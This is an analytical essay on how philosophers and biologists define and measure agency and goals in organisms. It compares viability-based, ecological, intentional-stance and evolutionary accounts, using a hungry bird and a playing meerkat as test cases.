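Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, propose to measure agency by how much an organism's future viability depends on the way it chooses its actions. Let *V*(*x*, *E*) be the distance of the organism's state *x*, in an environment *E*, from the point at which it breaks down. Its policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation. The expected total of *V* over the next *T* hours is

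*J*(π) = E[∫₀ᵀ *V*(*x*, *E*) d*t*],

and agency is the size of the change in *J* for a small change in the policy:

*A* = |∂*J*/∂π|.

In words, "If survival strongly depends on appropriate action, agency is high." By this description, the hungry bird has high agency and the playing meerkat has very little. Whether the formula gives the same result depends on the choice of *V*.

The organism in the mathematical model burns 10 kJ an hour. Suppose it takes in 4 kJ an hour and can either keep its intake constant or raise it at the maximum rate of 2 kJ/h each hour. The difference in *J* between these two plans roughly approximates the derivative. The table gives this difference over three hours for two versions of *V*. In the first, *V* is 1 while the organism is alive and 0 after it dies, so *J* is the number of hours it lives. In the second, *V* is its energy reserve.

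| Reserve at the start | Difference in hours alive | Difference in total reserve (kJ × hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 kJ | 0 | 9 |
| 9 kJ | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 8 kJ | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1 kJ | 0.005 | 0.002 |

If *V* measures hours alive, agency is zero in the interior, greatest at the edge, and smaller again once the organism is doomed. If *V* measures reserves, agency is greatest in the interior, because both plans keep the organism alive for the full three hours and the difference between them has longer to build up. Reserves are a distance from death, as Solé and colleagues' definition requires, but the definition matches their verbal description only if *V* stops rising once the organism is safe.

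If agency is low wherever there is slack, critics could call that a defect in the measure. We would normally say a person with a free day has more scope for action than one with a single way out of a burning building, but the second person would score higher. The measure also doesn't reflect how well an organism chooses. In the table, an organism that chose between the two plans by tossing a coin would score the same as one that always chose the better plan.

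Defenders could reply that this is a finding, because an organism in the interior can have many options with little depending on which it chooses. They could also look further ahead. Over six hours instead of three, the organism with 30 kJ dies after five hours if it never raises its intake, so its choice makes a difference of one hour of life. By the same reasoning, a meerkat at play would have some agency if play improved its chances months later.

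Another defence is to treat agency as a lasting capacity and average it over many situations. Solé and colleagues do something like this when they chart whole kinds of organism, with minimal organisms at the low end of the agency scale and humans at the high end. If they scored single moments, a person eating dinner might rank below a hungry bacterium. But the average would depend on how often each organism is close to its limits, which biologists have measured for very few species.

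### Goals in the pattern of behaviour

Denis Walsh's ecological account, which Fulda also draws on, defines goals by what an animal would have done in different circumstances, not by survival. A cheetah has the goal of catching a gazelle if it would turn whichever way the gazelle jumped. More generally, if the goal had required another action, the animal would usually have taken it.

Fulda compares goals with the viscosity of a fluid. Honey and milk are made of different molecules, but physicists can describe how both flow without tracking them. Likewise, a cheetah and an amoeba hunt by different mechanisms, but both can have the goal of catching prey. Fulda would use the ecological account to say what goals are and the organisational account to explain how a physical system can have them.

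The meerkat would pass this test if it followed its playmate round an obstacle, held back against a weaker partner to keep the game going, and looked for another partner when the first one left. Its goal would then be to keep playing, whether or not play helped it survive.

It is less clear that the hungry bird has survival as a goal. A bird feeds when it is hungry, shelters when it is cold and flees from hawks, so it may have a separate goal for each of these needs and no goal of staying alive. To find out, an observer would need a danger that the bird has no inherited response to but could learn is deadly. People pass such a test when they leave a building because of a carbon monoxide alarm. Some insects fail a similar test for reproduction. *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025) mentions insects that lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently because they mistake the bonnets for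 water.

DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that tests of this kind count too many outcomes as goals. Animals tend towards death by many routes and from many starting points, but nobody thinks that death is their goal. Fulda's version of the test can exclude death as a goal, because if the hungry bird could die only by flying left, it would not fly left for that reason. But the test can't distinguish between goals that would lead to the same action in every situation an observer has tried. Inferring a reward from behaviour has the same problem.

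The philosopher Daniel Dennett judged whether a system has goals by whether attributing them helps us predict its behaviour. A person playing against a chess program can ignore its code, assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and expect it to make a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He held that if we can reliably predict a system in this way, it has beliefs and goals, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them. By contrast, saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground would not improve on the prediction we get from gravity.

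Assuming that the hungry bird wants to survive predicts its behaviour well, although the rule "it feeds when its fat is low" may work equally well. Assuming that the well-fed meerkat wants to survive predicts very little, and much less than assuming that it wants to play. Dennett and the biologist Michael Levin nevertheless thought that an agent's tasks begin with self-preservation, in a passage that the science writer Philip Ball quotes in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*. In their view, an agent must be able to use information to perform tasks, but it need not be conscious or have a mind.

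### One purpose for all traits

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that biologists may usefully treat an organism as an agent only if its evolved traits all serve one overall goal. If a bird's wings, eyes and gut each served a different end, the bird as a whole would have no goal.

An organism's traits usually work together because most of its genes can reach the next generation only if the organism reproduces, and each has the same chance of being passed on. One exception is the t haplotype, a stretch of DNA that some male house mice can pass to about nine in ten of their young instead of half. Mice with two copies often die young, and the surviving males are sterile. The haplotype spreads at the expense of the mouse's other genes, so a biologist could not understand the mouse's sperm by assuming that everything in the mouse serves one purpose.

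In Okasha's account, an organism's overall goal is reproductive success, and survival is only a means to it. DiFrisco and Gawne describe an extreme case, the male antechinus, a small marsupial. It mates so frantically in the breeding season that it becomes anaemic, bleeds in the gut and soon dies. Males kept away from females in experiments live longer. Mating this way shortens the male's life, but it may be the best he can do to produce offspring.

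Play fits into this account if it helps meerkats leave more offspring. If play makes no difference to how many offspring they leave, it does not conflict with their other traits, so we can still treat the meerkat as an agent, but we can't say it plays in pursuit of its goal. Fitness slack makes such judgements harder, because a trait that works slightly against the others can persist.

### The dispute over biological agency

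Part of the disagreement is about what "agency" means. In *Concepts of Agency*, Moss (2024) describes how Okasha orders its meanings from the weakest, any action that starts inside a system, to the strongest, action that expresses a prior mental intention. Even a bacterium is an agent in the weakest sense. *Naturalizing relevance realization*, which defends explanations in terms of goals, uses a definition between these two, a living system's ability to start actions according to its own norms.

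DiFrisco and Gawne think biologists don't need such a definition. They argue that in most organisms, goal-directed behaviour is an adaptation, and its goals are outcomes that natural selection favoured. In people, and perhaps in a few other animals with complex brains, it can also come from a mental representation of a goal, such as winning a game. They see nothing else common to yeast, ferns and mammals that a concept of agency could explain.

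Much of their case is that claims about goals are hard to test. If a stem cell dies instead of developing into another type of cell, an observer could say that it failed to reach its goal or that death was its goal, and its behaviour would not show which was right. Saying that a wound heals because the body has the goal of healing does not help anyone predict which wounds will fail to heal, but studying the signals between cells can. DiFrisco also warned in Quanta Magazine (2026) that talk of agency throughout biology risks implying that every living thing has a hidden self-awareness.

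This position is not very restrictive for the hungry bird, since selection explains why birds feed when their fat is low. It is more restrictive for the meerkat. DiFrisco and Gawne seem too strict in holding that researchers can establish goals unrelated to reproduction only in people, because people can report what they have in mind. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then, away from the lever, made them ill after they ate the pellets. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less. Pressing no longer produced any pellets, so the rats could not have learned anything new from it. Their behaviour had depended on what they expected to get and how much they wanted it. An experimenter could look for something similar in play.

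Ball replies to DiFrisco and Gawne that agency is a phenomenon to explain, not a rival to natural selection. Selection produced the eye, but biologists still need optics to understand how an eye works. Similarly, we cannot tell whether a particular fox will chase a particular hare just from knowing that foxes evolved to chase hares. The fox may not be hungry enough, it may have young to look after, or the chase may be too dangerous. Somebody could call its choice adaptive whether it chases the hare or not.

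Ball is right that such a loose appeal to adaptation predicts nothing. But biologists who use dynamic programming already calculate, without a theory of agency, how an animal's best choice depends on its hunger, its young and the danger it faces. To meet the sceptics' challenge, defenders would need a theory that predicts the fox's choices better than those models do.

People also see goals where there are none. DiFrisco and Gawne cite a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people watched a film of moving triangles and a circle and described them as chasing or helping one another. Ball replies that the viewers were largely right, because Heider and Simmel had designed the movements to tell a story. He also claims that a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, pursues its prey much as a fox does, though with simpler links between sensing and movement. But phages can't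 propel themselves and only meet bacteria by drifting into them, so his example illustrates the risk DiFrisco and Gawne describe.

Potter and Mitchell (2022) go further than Ball in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, claiming that a whole organism can be a cause in its own right. They list eight criteria for being such a cause, including persistence and activity that starts within the organism. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that no experiment could confirm this claim, because an experimenter can't disturb a whole cell without disturbing its parts. Fulda's comparison with viscosity avoids this problem. Physicists don't need to disturb a fluid separately from its molecules to find viscosity useful, and biologists could find goals useful in the same way. Biologists would still have to show that attributing a goal to an organism lets them predict something.

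### Goals unrelated to survival

If play made no difference to how long meerkats lived or how many young they raised, it could not succeed or fail under the organisational account, Barandiaran and Egbert's norms or Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition. These accounts could allow goals that affect survival only after months or years, but not goals that never affect it. The same is true of Solé and colleagues' measure if *V* stops rising once an animal is safe. López-Díaz and Gershenson are slightly more permissive, because they think some organisms can remake the norms that define their future viability, but even those norms concern viability.

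Okasha's account allows an organism to have a goal that conflicts with survival, as in the antechinus, but only if the goal serves reproduction. DiFrisco and Gawne set the same condition for any organism that can't mentally represent goals. For them, wide survival slack is not a problem, since selection can still shape what an animal does when its survival is not at risk, but wide fitness slack is a problem because it leaves behaviour that selection does not explain in detail.

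Only Walsh's and Dennett's accounts allow the meerkat to have play as a goal even if play has no effect on survival or reproduction. Slack makes goals easier to find on these accounts, because an animal that can survive in many ways can show which it prefers. If the meerkat became so hungry that it had to spend all its time looking for food, it would stop playing whether or not it still wanted to. An observer could learn more by feeding it and watching whether it went back to its playmate.
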